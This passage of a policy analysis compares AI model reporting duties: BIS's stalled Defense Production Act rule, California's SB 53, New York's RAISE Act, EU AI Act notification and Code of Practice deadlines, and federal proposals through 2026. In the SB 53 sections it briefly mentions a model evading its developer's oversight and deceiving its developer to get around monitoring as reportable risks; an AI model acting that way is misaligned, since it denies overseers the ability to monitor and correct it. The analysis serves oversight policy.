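Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that hindered US dominance in AI, or propose to do so. A proposed rule imposes no duties, so BIS had nothing to suspend and could comply by leaving the proposal alone. BIS does not seem to have announced what officials concluded about the rule.

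Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the proposal under "Final Rule Stage" in BIS's spring 2025 agenda, months after the revocation. This is weak evidence that BIS meant to finish it, because the entry was not new and BIS may have carried it over from an earlier agenda. By contrast, the entry for the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation on chip exports that the Trump administration planned to repeal, began with "Rescinding".

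In February 2026, a website that tracks federal rules still listed no final rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Commerce Department withdrew a draft AI regulation the following month, but that draft was about chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

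BIS therefore never answered the comments on timing. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act requires an agency to respond to comments in writing when it publishes a final regulation, and BIS has not published one. Nobody outside the government knows whether BIS was persuaded by the Chamber's proposal for annual reports or MIRI's proposal for ad hoc ones.

### What the revocation left in place

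When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to collect information from AI developers, along with the definitions and interim thresholds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had borrowed from the order. BIS kept its power to survey industry because Trump left in place the other two authorities it had cited for the proposed regulation, the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that delegates powers under the Act.

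BIS could still send AI developers a one-off survey, as it did in January 2024. Reviving the proposed quarterly reporting requirement would be harder. BIS would have to finish the rulemaking and find a new justification, since the 2024 proposal was written to carry out Biden's order.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers lapsed in October and November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). Congress then moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The current extension added ten weeks, to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026).

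If the Act lapsed again, BIS could still demand information for two more years, until December 2028. That would be long enough for a survey, but a poor basis for a quarterly reporting duty with no end date.

H.R. 7688, a House bill, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The Congressional Research Service notes that it would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000. The higher fine would still be trivial for a company that can afford a billion-dollar cluster. The bill would set up a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, possibly including AI, affect national defense. None of these changes would give AI developers a reporting schedule.

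### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS proposed. Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. The default interval is the same as in the BIS proposal. The law does not define "reasonable", so a developer could probably switch to six months and might try to argue for a year.

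These summaries cover much less than BIS's questions. They cover only the risks of models that a company is already using, such as a model evading its developer's oversight, but they include models that the public has never seen.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also publish a general safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification.

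Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office.

The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could steal the weights of a developer's most valuable model and the developer would have no duty to report it under this provision. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has to make that judgment, as it would under a material-change trigger.

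SB 53 adds the computing power used for fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original training run, so it clearly covers a model that passes 10^26 operations only when fine-tuning is included. BIS left open whether to count fine-tuning.

### New York's 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

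Most large developers will be subject to both laws, so New York's shorter deadline will often determine when they file both reports. A developer that discovered an incident on April 16, the day after a quarterly filing date, would have to inform New York by April 19 and California by May 1. Under BIS's quarterly schedule, the next notification would be due on July 15, and BIS would learn of the incident only if one of its questions covered it.

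### Two weeks' notice in the European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to what MIRI wanted, because it requires notice of a model before training is complete. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of BIS's threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025.

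The second half of that trigger deals with the problem that a run passes the threshold long after it starts. The Act's preamble reasons that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. A developer that knows this on the day it decides to train has two weeks from the decision. The two training runs in the earlier comparison would then look like this:

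| Schedule | Decision on May 1, start on June 1 | Decision on January 10, start on July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's quarterly dates | July 15, 44 days after the start | January 15, 167 days before the start |
| EU AI Act | May 15, 17 days before the start | January 24, 158 days before the start |

The first half of the trigger still applies to developers that claim not to have known. On the smallest cluster covered by BIS's proposal, running at a third of its theoretical speed, a model would pass 10^25 operations in about three and a half days. The notification would be due two weeks later, about halfway through a five-week run to 10^26. A developer could still delay the notice by describing an early decision as a mere idea, but not past that due date.

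The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets more detailed deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. A signatory must settle its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. By the time of release, it must normally also submit a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

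After a model's release, the code requires updates both in response to events and on a schedule. A signatory must update its model report when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If it plans a change that would undermine that case, it must update the report before the change reaches users. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. This schedule limits how long a company can go without reporting because it considers every change immaterial.

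The code also sets incident deadlines according to the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the event. An incident also triggers periodic reporting. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

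The EU Act's main gap is that it regulates only companies that place models on the EU market, so it generally won't cover a model used only inside a US laboratory. California's quarterly summaries cover such models. None of the EU, California and New York laws requires owners of large computing clusters to report them, as half of BIS's proposal would have done.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
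|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Fixed interval, for risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Before or at release | The public |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice |
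| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Model passes 10^25 operations, or the provider learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Release | Normally by release | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Fixed interval, for the most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | AI Office |
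| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | Two to 15 days, then every four weeks until resolved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

There is little public evidence yet of how well these deadlines work. California keeps the quarterly summaries and incident reports confidential, and its Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymized totals until 2027. New York's duties have not begun. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. The AI Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Readers could notice that a known model is missing from the list, but they could not tell from it whether a developer gave notice on time.

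### Federal proposals since the revocation

No mandatory federal schedule appears to have replaced BIS's. In December 2025 Trump ordered the head of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The order did not set how often companies should report. Under SB 53, California can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

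The most important federal step in 2026 was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on AI security. It also sets up a voluntary framework for frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

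Under this arrangement, access is timed to a model's release. Officials could learn more about a model than they would have from BIS's questionnaire, since they could test it themselves. But with 30 days of access around a release, they would not learn about a training run six months ahead, or about a model the company keeps for its own use.

Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, a commentary for the legal website Lawfare, that the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. The details are therefore hard to judge, and it was unclear even which models the framework covered. Conner's title describes it as a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that developers may find it hard to decline. Because the schedule is unpublished, it is also hard for a company near the threshold to know whether to prepare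 for it.

A House bill introduced on June 25, 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The duty would depend on what a developer finds in its models, so the bill would need a workable definition of a dangerous capability. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), a broader bill, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI.

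Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the plan came as a federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. MIRI had asked BIS to collect similar information in 2024. This information would be difficult to collect through event triggers, because a company's reliance on AI for research can grow gradually without any single event to report. Regular reports would show the trend if companies measured that reliance the same way each time.
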